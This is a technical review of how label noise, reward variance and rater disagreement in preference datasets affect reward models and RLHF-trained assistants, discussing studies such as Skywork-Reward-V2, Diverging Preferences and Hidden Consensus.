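In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the size of the drop in accuracy did not predict the size of the drop in policy quality. On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of labels lowered ordinary DPO's accuracy by only five points but lowered its win rate from 87% to 34%. On UltraFeedback, flipping 40% lowered accuracy from 68% to 52%, close to chance, but lowered the win rate only from 67% to 64%. DPO has no separate reward model, so accuracy here means how well the policy's own probabilities rank the test pairs. The flips also depended on features of the text, so they may have taught the UltraFeedback policy a habit that the judge favored.

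Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer an explanation for part of this. Reinforcement learning compares the rewards of outputs that the policy already tends to write. If those rewards are nearly identical, the policy has little to learn from, even if their order is perfect. Reward variance measures how much the scores vary across the policy's own outputs to a prompt. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to this variance raised to the power −1/3, whatever the reward model's accuracy.

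In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models, all normalised to the same scale. One ranked every pair correctly, but its rewards had a variance of only 0.11. It improved the policy much more slowly than reward models that ranked about 60% to 66% of pairs correctly on the policy's outputs but whose rewards had variances of 0.44 to 0.63. After one pass through the data, improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs.

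The negative figure makes accuracy look less useful than it is. It comes from only six reward models, one of which the researchers deliberately built to be perfectly accurate but give nearly the same reward to every response. Accuracy also mattered more as training went on, since policies trained on inaccurate rewards stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse. Reward variance and accuracy together predicted improvement better than either did alone, with a correlation of 0.94. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* found that moderately accurate reward models trained the best policies. That could be because the most accurate models had low variance, but nobody has checked.

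The theory suggests that flipped labels can do harm by making a reward model less confident, even when its accuracy doesn't fall. Developers can correct a uniform loss of confidence by rescaling the rewards, but rescaling doesn't correct the extra compression of reward gaps between clearly better and clearly worse responses.

The best evidence that more accurate reward models produce better policies comes from *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), which used 17 reward models to train policies from the same 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the CARE benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on M-RewardBench explained less than 10%. Both comparisons used the same reward models, so how well accuracy predicted policy quality depended on the choice of test pairs.

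A weak correlation between accuracy and policy quality can also come from comparing reward models with similar accuracy. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.37 on one benchmark, but the reward models all scored between 73% and 76%. A measure of whether their stated reasons were sound had a correlation of 0.95 with policy quality.

How a developer uses the scores also matters. Best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. Consistent with this, accuracy on the test pairs in *RewardBench 2* (2025) strongly predicted best-of-n results across 113 reward models. For RLHF training, it also mattered whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family of language models.

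## Filtering the preference data of chat assistants

Raters can check a summary against the original post, but they often have nothing to check a chat assistant's reply against, because people ask assistants about anything. This leaves raters more room to disagree about what a good reply is. Several groups have tried to clean assistant data by removing, reversing or softening the labels that look least reliable. Most pairs have only one vote, which isn't enough to tell whether that vote was a mistake, so researchers usually use other models to identify unreliable labels.

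### Agreement figures from different projects

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, and the team of about 40 contractors who judged its replies. Raters who supplied its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, about as often as the raters who judged summaries for OpenAI in 2020. A second group, who supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time.

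Anthropic managed its raters much less closely. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They chose workers by spot-checking their writing, assuming that people who write well also judge well, and hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked one. The researchers' own choices agreed with the crowdworkers' about 63% of the time.

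The highest figure in the table below comes from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), in which people compared assistants trained in different ways.

| Who was compared | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two InstructGPT training raters | Replies to users' instructions | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| Two InstructGPT raters outside the training group | Replies to users' instructions | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
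| An Anthropic researcher and a crowdworker | Two replies in a conversation | about 63% |
| Two students (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | Two chatbot responses, or "no preference" | 59%, kappa 0.40 |
| Two evaluators (Wang and colleagues) | Replies from differently trained assistants, or a tie | 93% |

The students have the lowest percentage, but they could also answer "no preference", which made them less likely to agree by chance. The percentages therefore don't rank the raters from worst to best. With two options, 63% agreement gives a kappa of 0.26, well below the students' 0.40.

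Kappa doesn't make the tasks comparable either, because it doesn't correct for how close the two replies in each pair are. Wang and colleagues' evaluators compared assistants that often differed a great deal, while Anthropic's crowdworkers often chose between two replies from the same model. The Anthropic figure also has a margin of error of about five points, because it comes from about 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues suspect that this sample was unusual, since their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. The researchers and crowdworkers may also have had different standards, as in OpenAI's 2019 project.

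The version of kappa also affects the measured agreement. Datasets with graded scores often use a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Suppose two raters score replies from 1 to 4 and always differ by one point, with 1s paired with 2s and 3s paired with 4s. If all four scores are equally common, ordinary kappa is −0.33, which is worse than chance. A common weighted version divides the average squared difference, which is 1, by the 2.5 expected by chance and subtracts the result from 1, giving 0.60.

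### Ten reward models vote on each label

Wang and colleagues tried to find the bad labels in HH-RLHF, the dataset from Anthropic's project. It has about 170,000 comparisons, and they set aside 10% for validation. Their method has four steps:

1. Train ten reward models on the same labels, each time in a different random order. All ten start from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.
2. For each pair, take the score of the reply the rater chose and subtract the score of the reply the rater rejected. This gives ten differences.
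3. Average the ten differences. The researchers call this average, μ, the preference strength.
4. Sort the pairs by μ and divide them into groups.

In one pair, the user asked for a singer's home address, and the rater chose a refusal over a reply that gave an address. This pair has a strength of 9.16. In another pair, both replies ask the user what kind of running they have in mind, and the strength is 0.0027. When the strength is negative, the models on average score the rejected reply higher than the chosen one. About a quarter of the training pairs have a negative strength, and Wang and colleagues treat many of these labels as errors.

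They checked this by having GPT-4 label the validation pairs. It agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strengths, 54.4% of 500 pairs with strengths near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest strengths. In that last group, GPT-4 therefore usually agreed with the reward models rather than the rater.

The researchers then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data and tested it on the validation set.

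| Rank by preference strength | Reward model trained on these pairs alone | Effect of changing the labels or the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20%, mostly negative | Worse than guessing | Reversing the labels raised accuracy |
| 20% to 40%, near zero | About as good as guessing | Softening the labels did almost nothing |
| 40% to 90% | Much better than guessing | |
| Highest 10% | Good, but not the best | Softening the labels helped a lot |

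Softening the labels, or label smoothing, probably does little for the near-zero pairs. Their labels are already split between the two replies, so the model gives both similar scores. On the strongest pairs, smoothing limits how far apart the scores can move. Without it, the training loss on these pairs quickly fell to almost zero, and Wang and colleagues think the model was learning surface patterns.

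They also tested leaving out the suspect pairs. When they started with the strongest pairs and added weaker ones, validation accuracy didn't fall with longer training as long as the set contained no suspected errors. When they started with the weakest pairs, they needed a large amount of good data to undo the harm.

Another change, the adaptive margin, sets a separate target μ for the score gap in each pair. The loss becomes −log σ(d − μ), where d is the chosen reply's score minus the rejected reply's. The paper prints μ outside the logistic function, but there it would be a constant with no effect on training, so this is presumably the intended formula. When the two scores are equal, the gradient of the loss with respect to d has magnitude 0.88 for μ = 2, 0.50 for μ = 0 and 0.12 for μ = −2. The margin therefore gives more weight to labels that the ten models' scores support and less to labels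 they don't.

To test the effect on assistants, Wang and colleagues trained policies with PPO and no drift penalty. With the ordinary reward model, or with the margin alone, the policy's drift rose sharply and erratically late in training. When they also reversed or softened the suspect labels, the drift rose steadily.

GPT-4 then judged the assistants' replies. All four modified reward models, including the one with only the margin, gave clearly better results than the ordinary one on 100 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. The improvement was smaller on 100 ordinary requests for help. Raters of the harmful conversations had to choose the *worse* reply, so anyone who forgot this would have recorded a reversed label. That might explain why correcting labels helped more on the harmful prompts, although nobody has tested it.

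### A suspect label may be a minority opinion

Much of this evidence would look the same if the raters had made no mistakes. Suppose that 70% of people prefer the longer of two replies, 30% prefer the shorter, and each pair gets one honest vote. Ten reward models trained on these votes will learn that longer is better, so the pairs on which someone chose the shorter reply will get negative strengths. A model trained only on those pairs will learn that shorter is better and will match 30% of the validation labels, which is worse than guessing. Reversing the labels of those pairs before training raises the match to 70%. Wang and colleagues obtained these results with their weakest pairs.

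Reversing the minority's votes also changes the reward. Under the original votes, the longer reply's reward should be higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. After the reversal, every label marks the longer reply as better, so the gap can grow without limit, and a policy trained on this reward will write longer replies than the raters wanted.

The 25% of pairs with negative strength also means little more than that the ten reward models together are 75% accurate on their training data. Any reward model that learns general patterns from noisy labels, without memorising them, will contradict some of those labels. The contradicted pairs are a mixture of wrong labels, minority opinions and pairs that the models misjudge.

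One result suggests that some of the suspect labels contained useful information. On the validation set with its original human labels, the reward models trained without any reversed or softened labels were the most accurate. Wang and colleagues say these models had overfitted to noise, but random mistakes on pairs outside the training data are impossible to predict, so the models must have learned something about the raters that carried over to new pairs. This could be a real preference or a mistake that many raters share. It could also come from the habits of individual raters, since one conversation typically supplied about four comparisons, which may have been divided between the training and validation sets.

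This method is more dangerous when annotators share the same mistake. Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers often preferred replies with broken web links because few of them checked the links. Reward models trained on these choices will probably learn to score replies with links higher. If one careful rater finds that a link is dead and chooses the other reply, all ten models may disagree with the only correct label, and a filter would then reverse it.

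Agreement among models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among people who judge separately. Ten reward models trained on the same labels make mostly the same errors, as do the ensembles that Coste and colleagues trained. GPT-4 is a more independent check, but it may share some biases with raters and reward models, such as favoring confident, well-written answers. It agreed with the human evaluators 91% of the time in Wang and colleagues' study, but they were comparing finished assistants, so this doesn't establish how well GPT-4 judges the close pairs in the training data.

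### Does the data need large gaps or uniform ones?

Lin and colleagues, who got better policies by selecting pairs with large quality gaps than by selecting at random, also asked whether reward models learn better from pairs with diverse or consistent quality gaps. They used the same Anthropic data, setting aside 40,000 pairs for training policies and using the remaining 120,000 or so for reward models. Their selections kept between 40% and 90% of the reward-model pairs, with the same mix of helpfulness and harmlessness as before.

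The win rates differ between the two kinds of prompt, which the overall figures don't show. Each cell in the table gives the win rate against the reply that a person had preferred, first on requests for help, then on prompts that test for harmful replies.

| Starting model | All pairs | Best random selection | Best large-gap selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 52%, 77% | 51%, 72% | 59%, 81% |
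| Llama 2 7B | 74%, 86% | 72%, 89% | 86%, 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 61%, 68% | 61%, 77% | 66%, 84% |

These results don't clearly support Lin and colleagues' claim that the filter had a stronger effect on harmlessness, because the gain over using all the data is larger on helpfulness for two of the three models. The percentages match fractions of 256, so each was probably measured on 256 prompts and has a margin of error of up to six points. With DPO, keeping the 60% of pairs with the largest gaps raised Llama 2's overall win rate from 67% to 74%.

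However, the design can't isolate the effect of consistency, because removing the smallest gaps both raises the average gap and narrows the spread. For Llama 2, the average rose from 1.28 to 1.89 and the variance fell from 1.13 to 0.93, and the other two models followed the same pattern. Separating the two effects would require training sets with the same average gap but different spreads.

Lin and colleagues' filter also differs from Wang and colleagues' method in that it ranked pairs by the size of the gap and ignored its direction. It therefore kept the pairs on which the reward model's scores most strongly contradicted the rater, whereas Wang and colleagues would have reversed those labels. In the fifth of the data with the largest gaps, about 17% of the human labels differed from GPT-4's, so the filtered set probably still contained many of the contradicted labels. The improvement in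 these policies therefore didn't come from removing the labels that the reward model's scores most strongly contradicted.

The filter removed many labels on close pairs, where GPT-4 matched the human choice less than half the time. But *Diverging Preferences* showed that a small predicted gap is a poor indicator of whether people disagree.

### People and models label 40 million pairs

The largest of these projects, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), relied on people as well as models. It collected 40 million pairs from public datasets, and over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or replies written by language models.

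Adding more of this data without filtering it did little good. The researchers trained one reward model on each of 39 public datasets and another on all of them together. The combined model averaged 68.9 across seven benchmarks, slightly below the best single-dataset model, which averaged 69.4. The models trained on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two NVIDIA datasets with human labels, averaged 63.6 and 68.2.

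The cleaning process has two stages. In the first, people label a "gold" set, using search engines to check facts and language models to help test code, but they make the final decisions themselves. In the second, language models label a larger "silver" set, with up to eight similar human-labeled pairs provided for each silver pair.

The researchers train a reward model on the silver set and use the gold set to find where it fails. For each gold pair the model gets wrong, they fetch eight similar unlabelled pairs. For each pair it gets right with confidence p, they fetch 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs at 60% confidence and one at 90%. They run this loop eight times.

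The second stage covers the remaining tens of millions of pairs without new human labels. It uses a separate reward model trained only on the human-verified labels. One filter keeps a pair if the recorded label matches the preference of this model and that of either the best first-stage model or the language-model judges. The researchers trained their main reward models on 26 million of the 40 million pairs. They also trained an experimental version that added discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

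To find out how much the human labels contributed, Liu and colleagues repeated the first stage with models doing all the filtering. The table shows average benchmark scores for an earlier, smaller version of the dataset.

| Training data | At the start | After four rounds | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models alone | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
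| Filtered by models alone, plus reversed labels | 70.5 | 72.0 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus reversed labels | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Most of the improvement came from human guidance. Without it, eight rounds of filtering gained only two points over unfiltered data. Reversing rejected labels added four points when people had guided the process but 0.3 when they hadn't, so models on their own were poor at finding the labels that needed reversing.

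The labelling procedure also mattered. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two replies, their labels raised the average score by 0.4 points, within the 0.6-point difference between the data subsets in that test. Notes on what a good answer needed raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure, with search engines and other tools, raised it to 3.2. Many of the original labels were probably wrong about things that can be looked up. About three quarters of the pairs the researchers classified had fairly objective answers.

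### Opposite preferences in the same dataset

Liu and colleagues also report that mixing pairs with opposite preferences made reward models learn spurious features, such as whether a reply was in plain text. Writing down the preference behind each pair in advance helped them avoid such conflicts. They give no numbers and call these early findings under-studied.

A plausible explanation is that when raters are evenly split over length, length has almost no effect on the reward, so any small difference that doesn't cancel out determines the scores. If 52% of the chosen replies happen to be in plain text, the reward model may learn little from those pairs except a preference for plain text.

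Anthropic's experience suggests that opposite preferences aren't always harmful. A reward model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and the reverse was also true. One trained on both learned to favour help in some conversations and refusal in others, and larger models handled the mixture better. Here the prompt shows which standard applies, since a request to plan a robbery needs a different kind of reply from a request to plan a holiday. Some other preferences can't be inferred from the prompt, such as whether a user asking for holiday advice wants two sentences or ten.

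This suggests that if the text, or a note about the rater, can explain why two labels conflict, a developer can add that information and keep both labels instead of filtering them out. Liu and colleagues mostly filtered, giving priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarding those on which an annotator couldn't decide. They acknowledge that their procedure may fail to capture minority preferences.

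### Errors removed, or easier tests?

Filtering can raise a benchmark score without removing any errors. Wang and colleagues' third validation set contains only pairs on which GPT-4 and the human label agree. In the example with longer and shorter replies, if GPT-4 always preferred the longer one, this filter would leave only pairs on which the rater also chose the longer reply. A reward model that always favours length would then score 100%, although 30% of people prefer the shorter reply.

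Liu and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their own results. They looked through the benchmarks and found that the pairs had clear winners, which they suggest may be why training on clear, verified preferences raised the scores so much. The results from *CharacterFlywheel* make this more plausible, since the choice of test pairs affected accuracy more than the choice of training labels did.

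Clear-cut test pairs can't account for all of Skywork's gain, because the gain was also large on PPE Preference. This benchmark contains 16,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots, so many of its pairs should be close. The main 8-billion-parameter Skywork model matched 77.3% of these votes, compared with 64.2% for the best earlier open reward model. The gain was larger on PPE Correctness, where each question has a known answer and the score rose from 64.4% to 83.4%.

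Some of the gain may, however, come from training on votes from the same source as the PPE votes. The public datasets that Liu and colleagues tested included other Chatbot Arena votes, and a reward model trained only on 100,000 of those, without filtering, matched 69.4% of the PPE votes.

The best evidence that filtering removed real errors comes from asking people to judge the pairs again. Liu and colleagues randomly sampled pairs that their two reward models had marked to keep or reverse, and compared each decision with human judgement.

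| Models that made the decision | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older 8B Skywork model | 69% | 57% |
| Older 27B Skywork model | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Model trained on human-verified labels | 84% | 88% |
| That model and the best first-stage model | 86% | 92% |

Combining the two older models was no better than using the larger one alone. If their errors had been independent, adding the second model should have helped, as extra votes did with OpenAI's summary raters. A model trained on better human labels did help.

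The 92% also shows that few of the reversed labels reflected the view of a sizeable minority. If 30% of people had sincerely agreed with the old labels, only about 70% of the new judgements would have favoured the reversal. But the second stage contained none of the pairs that people had originally labelled, so the result mainly shows that this filter can correct machine labels, and it leaves open whether the people who disagreed with the majority in Anthropic's data were wrong.

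The better reward model also produced better assistants. A Llama 3.1 model averaged 40.9 on four benchmarks when trained against it, and 34.4 when trained against the older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model. However, the two reward models also differed in size, starting model and amount of training data, so filtering may explain only part of the improvement.

A developer can test a filter that reverses human labels by having two new raters separately judge a sample of the pairs whose labels it would reverse. Suppose 70% of the new judgements favour the reversal. If the filter is plainly right on 70% of the pairs and plainly wrong on the rest, the two raters will nearly always agree. If instead people would split 70 to 30 on every pair, the raters will agree only 58% of the time, and the filter is removing real disagreement from the data.

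## When raters disagree for identifiable reasons

New votes on a pair of responses can show that people really disagree about it, but not why. A developer needs to know the reason to respond sensibly. The label needs correcting if half the raters missed a factual error, but there is no mistake to correct if half of them simply wanted a shorter reply.

*Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, sorts disagreements between raters by cause. The researchers then tested whether reward models and AI judges treat pairs of responses differently when raters disagree about them.

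### Divided pairs in two datasets

The study uses two datasets with several judgements per pair of responses. In MultiPref, crowdworkers and experts supplied four judgements of each pair. The experts had a graduate degree in a relevant subject, according to *ResponseRank*. Raters could record a tie, a slight preference or a clear preference. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. They also restored the pairs with the most disagreement, which the standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out.

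A pair counts as divided if raters preferred different responses and at least one of those preferences was significant. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs are divided, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. A pair is strongly divided if each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it, which is true of 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

The shares alone don't show that people want different things. If four raters had identical preferences but each made a mistake 12% of the time, at least one would dissent on 40% of pairs. The case for real disagreement depends on what the divided pairs look like.

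### Ten causes of disagreement

The researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. A pair can have more than one.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | Asked to act as a database server, one reply describes itself and the other imitates a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | Is gold or silver better for a gift necklace? One reply has 356 words, the other 53 | 38% | 44% |
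| Format | Two styles of hot pot, compared in a numbered list or under a heading for each city | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat, explained with or without the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one reply lists some and the other says there are none | 16% | 0% |
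| Capabilities | Given a sum in garbled spelling, one reply says it can't be evaluated and the other tries | 4% | 4% |
| Answer or refusal | Asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, one reply refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two replies reject a loaded question about Latinos, one more bluntly | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Asked about a problem in group theory, one reply offers a method for finding prime numbers | 14% | 24% |

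Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. More than 75% of the disagreements involve length, complexity, an unclear request or a similar factor, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes.

The mix of causes also depends on the prompts. Refusals cause a good deal of disagreement in MultiPref and hardly any in HelpSteer2, probably because MultiPref includes prompts that Anthropic collected to provoke harmful replies.

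To check the categories, three of the researchers coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when two coders had to choose exactly the same set of causes. A similar measure that gives partial credit for overlapping sets was 0.68 and 0.62. The coders agreed well above chance but often chose different causes for the same disagreement. With samples of 50 to 100 pairs, the larger percentages in the table have margins of error of roughly 10 to 14 points.

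A more serious weakness is that the coders inferred the causes of disagreement from the replies. Two replies nearly always differ in length, even when everyone prefers the same one. To show that length divides people, the researchers would need to code pairs the raters agreed on in the same way and find fewer large differences in length among them. The table is good evidence that most divided pairs offer reasonable grounds for disagreement, but weaker evidence that raters disagreed on those grounds.

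### Standard reward models still pick a winner

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. They combined the HelpSteer2 raters' helpfulness scores for each response and trained one model to predict the combined score. The table shows the average gap between that model's scores for the two responses in a pair.

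| HelpSteer2 test pairs | Average score gap |
|---|---|
| Raters agree on a winner | 1.57 |
| Strongly divided pairs | 1.34 |
| All divided pairs | 1.22 |
| Most raters call it a tie | 0.86 |

The gap on strongly divided pairs was 85% as large as on agreed ones. A policy trained on these scores would get almost as much extra reward for producing a response that half the raters prefer as for producing one that they all prefer.

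Bradley–Terry reward models did no better than chance at giving a smaller gap between the two responses' scores when raters were divided. When a strongly divided pair was compared with one that wasn't, the divided pair had the smaller gap 46% of the time on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2, against 50% for random scores. The comparison pairs may include some that raters agreed were ties, which have the smallest gaps of all and could push the figures below 50%.

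Training on every rater's vote didn't solve the problem. It lowered the average confidence in the favoured response from 79% to 67% on agreed MultiPref pairs, but also from 66% to 58% on agreed ties, and small score gaps were no better a sign that raters were divided. In theory, a reward model that fits every vote gives equal scores to an evenly divided pair. But these test pairs were new, so the model had to predict disagreement from the text alone. The Bradley–Terry models matched only 65% to 68% of individual votes, and they may have learned too little about raters' preferences to have much chance of predicting where raters would disagree.

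### When half the raters want a refusal

Suppose half the raters prefer an answer to the video-game request and half prefer a refusal, and the starting model refuses half the time. If the reward model gives both replies the same score, training does not change the policy.

Suppose the reward model predicts a 75% preference for the answer, perhaps because answers won slightly more often on similar prompts. The score gap is log 3, or about 1.1. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of answering by e^(1.1/0.1), which is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The policy would almost never refuse, or almost never answer if the same error had favoured refusals, even though the votes support neither result.

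When raters split evenly over whether a model should answer a prompt or refuse, a policy that always answers gives people the reply they prefer half the time, as would any mixture of answers and refusals. But the half who want an answer now always get their preferred reply, and the other half never do. If the same people want refusals on other prompts, they may not get their preferred reply there either.

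Equal scores don't produce a good policy either. If the model refuses at random half the time, someone who asks three times has a 7/8 chance of getting at least one answer. When an answer would be dangerous, that is hardly safer than always answering, and when it would be harmless, the refusals serve no purpose. A better reply might help with the game's story and leave out practical details, but comparing a full answer with a flat refusal can't show whether people would prefer it. To know that an alternative is worth testing, the developer first needs to know that raters disagree about the pair.

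### Predicting a range of scores

Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model that predicts a bell curve of scores for each response, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The mean represents how good people find the response on average, and σ represents how much their opinions vary. The difference between a rater's scores for A and B then follows a bell curve too, with mean μ(A) − μ(B) and variance

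σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρ · σ(A) · σ(B)

The correlation ρ reflects that a rater who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other. During training, the researchers set ρ to the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1.

The training target is the full set of raters' labels. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a significant preference for A. Negative differences work the same way for B. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the predicted and actual label distributions.

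The table below, a calculation that isn't from the study, shows two pairs of responses. The two responses in each pair have equal means, so the Bradley–Terry model would predict a 50% preference for both pairs.

| Predicted label | Standard deviation of the difference = 0.5 | Standard deviation of the difference = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant preference for A | 0.1% | 31% |
| Slight preference for A | 16% | 13% |
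| Tie | 68% | 13% |
| Slight preference for B | 16% | 13% |
| Significant preference for B | 0.1% | 31% |

Most people are indifferent to the first pair, while more than 60% feel strongly about the second.

For HelpSteer2, the researchers also trained a classifier that predicts how many raters will give a response each score from 1 to 5. They compared both methods with ordinary reward models and with an earlier bell-curve model trained only on which response won. Each cell gives accuracy on individual votes, followed by the chance of correctly telling a strongly divided pair from another pair.

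| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | 66%, 46% | 68%, 48% |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 65%, 44% | 68%, 49% |
| Earlier bell-curve model | 53%, 55% | 57%, 57% |
| Bell curve trained on all the labels | 66%, 62% | 68%, 58% |
| Classifier for scores from 1 to 5 | | 66%, 65% |

The new bell-curve model detected division better without losing accuracy, but 62% is still poor. If 11% of pairs are strongly divided, as in MultiPref, and a developer flags the 10% that look most divided, only about one flagged pair in five will be strongly divided, compared with one in nine pairs chosen at random. This estimate assumes that the detection scores follow bell curves. The study also trained no policies, so it doesn't show that detecting division this well improves an assistant.

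Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, found a flaw in bell-curve models that learn only from which response won. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted win rates unchanged, so the votes can't determine how large the spread is. Zhang and colleagues' model avoids this because the same doubling would change its predicted share of ties.

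As a remedy, Fang and colleagues propose recording whether each response clears a low bar and a high bar. With the bars at −1 and 1, if 84% of judgements place a response above the low bar and 16% place it above the high bar, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 4.

They report better reward models and policies on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. However, their bar labels came from other reward models and AI judges, whose outputs they reduced to a single score for each response. Such labels can't directly show that people disagree about a response, and some of the improvement may come from the extra information the labels carry about its quality.

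A bell curve also misrepresents raters who split into two opposed camps. If half the raters score a refusal 1 and half score it 5, the curve peaks at 3, a score that nobody gave. Wang, He and colleagues (*Diffusion Reward Models*, 2026) built a model that turns random noise into a possible score in several steps, much as image generators produce pictures. Running it many times gives scores whose distribution can have two peaks. They report that more peaks appeared as human disagreement grew, and that training against the model improved policies.

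RLHF still needs one number for each output. If half the raters give a refusal +2 and half give it −2, a full answer splits them the same way, and everyone gives a partial answer 0, then all three replies average 0 and training on the average favours none of them. If the developer subtracts the standard deviation from the average, the refusal and the full answer fall to −2 and the partial answer stays at 0. This rule favours replies that few people dislike over replies that some love, which seems sensible for dangerous requests but could make poems dull. Predicting the spread gives developers more information, but they still have to decide how much to penalise disagreement.

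### AI judges on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested a language model as a judge on the same kinds of pairs, with the option to declare a tie. The table shows how often it chose a winner.

| Test pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on a winner | 73% | 65% |
| Most raters call it a tie | 43% | 52% |
| All divided pairs | 74% | 57% |
| Strongly divided pairs | 76% | 65% |

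The judge named a winner at least as often on pairs that strongly divided raters as on pairs where they agreed. This may not be a mistake, since a judge that has to choose the better reply isn't predicting how people would vote. Whether it consistently favors the same side of these disagreements matters more.

When raters were divided between a reply that complied with a harmful request and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. In 77% of comparisons between two refusals, it favoured the one that encouraged the user to seek professional help. On unclear requests, its scores averaged 8.5 out of 10 for replies that covered several interpretations and 6.9 for replies that asked what the user meant.

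The researchers then used their classifier to find the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge to evaluate responses to real user requests. They read the top 50. In 21 cases, some models answered and others refused, and the judge preferred the answer every time. In another six, one model asked for clarification, and that model lost in five of them.

A developer whose assistant refuses such requests, or asks questions first, would therefore lose points for a choice that many people support. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks or scoring them separately. Separate scoring seems better, because a benchmark without these prompts would not show when an assistant refuses.

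### Unreliable raters or different tastes?

Some researchers still treat disagreement in these datasets as a matter of rater quality, with some success. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates a reliability for each of MultiPref's 227 annotators and uses it to adjust DPO training. This raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 39.3% to 44.4%, and its length-corrected win rate from 36.7% to 41.1%. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates that annotator reliability averages 0.65 in MultiPref and 0.62 in HelpSteer2, where individual annotators range from 0.48 to 0.70.

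Raters surely differ in care, and the taxonomy attributes some disagreement to errors. But a careful rater who likes short replies will also get a low reliability score if most others like long ones. The benchmark results can't separate carelessness from minority tastes, because AlpacaEval 2 relies on an AI judge. If that judge shares the majority's tastes, a model will score higher whether it was trained to ignore mistakes or to ignore minority tastes.

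### More than one acceptable reply

A rater who must choose one reply may be happy with both. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that pooling such choices into one winner discards valid replies. Their example is Malaysia's year of independence, which can reasonably be given as 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

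In one study, 20 Malaysians judged AI-written replies to prompts about topics such as religion, language and work. Three participants judged each of 107 prompts, marking each of three replies as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts, or 79%, at least two replies were each acceptable to two or more participants. The researchers conclude that choosing a single winner would usually discard a reply that a majority supports.

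Participants accepted 625 of the 963 replies they rated, or 65%. If every rating were an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have two or more replies with majority support, close to the observed 79%. The 79% therefore shows that participants found most replies acceptable, but not that the replies appealed to different groups or reflected different cultural views.

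Chua and colleagues also report that single-winner selection changes which reply looks most popular. Reply A won on 57 prompts and B on 36, although participants accepted B more often overall. But 44 prompts had no unique winner. If ties went to the earlier letter, independent ratings would give A about 56 wins, so the reversal may come from how ties were broken.

The participants' written reasons are better evidence. On a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three accepted a reply with practical advice, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business customs. A forced choice would have hidden that two participants valued both replies.

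The study did not train a reward model. A reward model trained on every vote would not have to discard the second reply, because it can give equally popular replies the same score.

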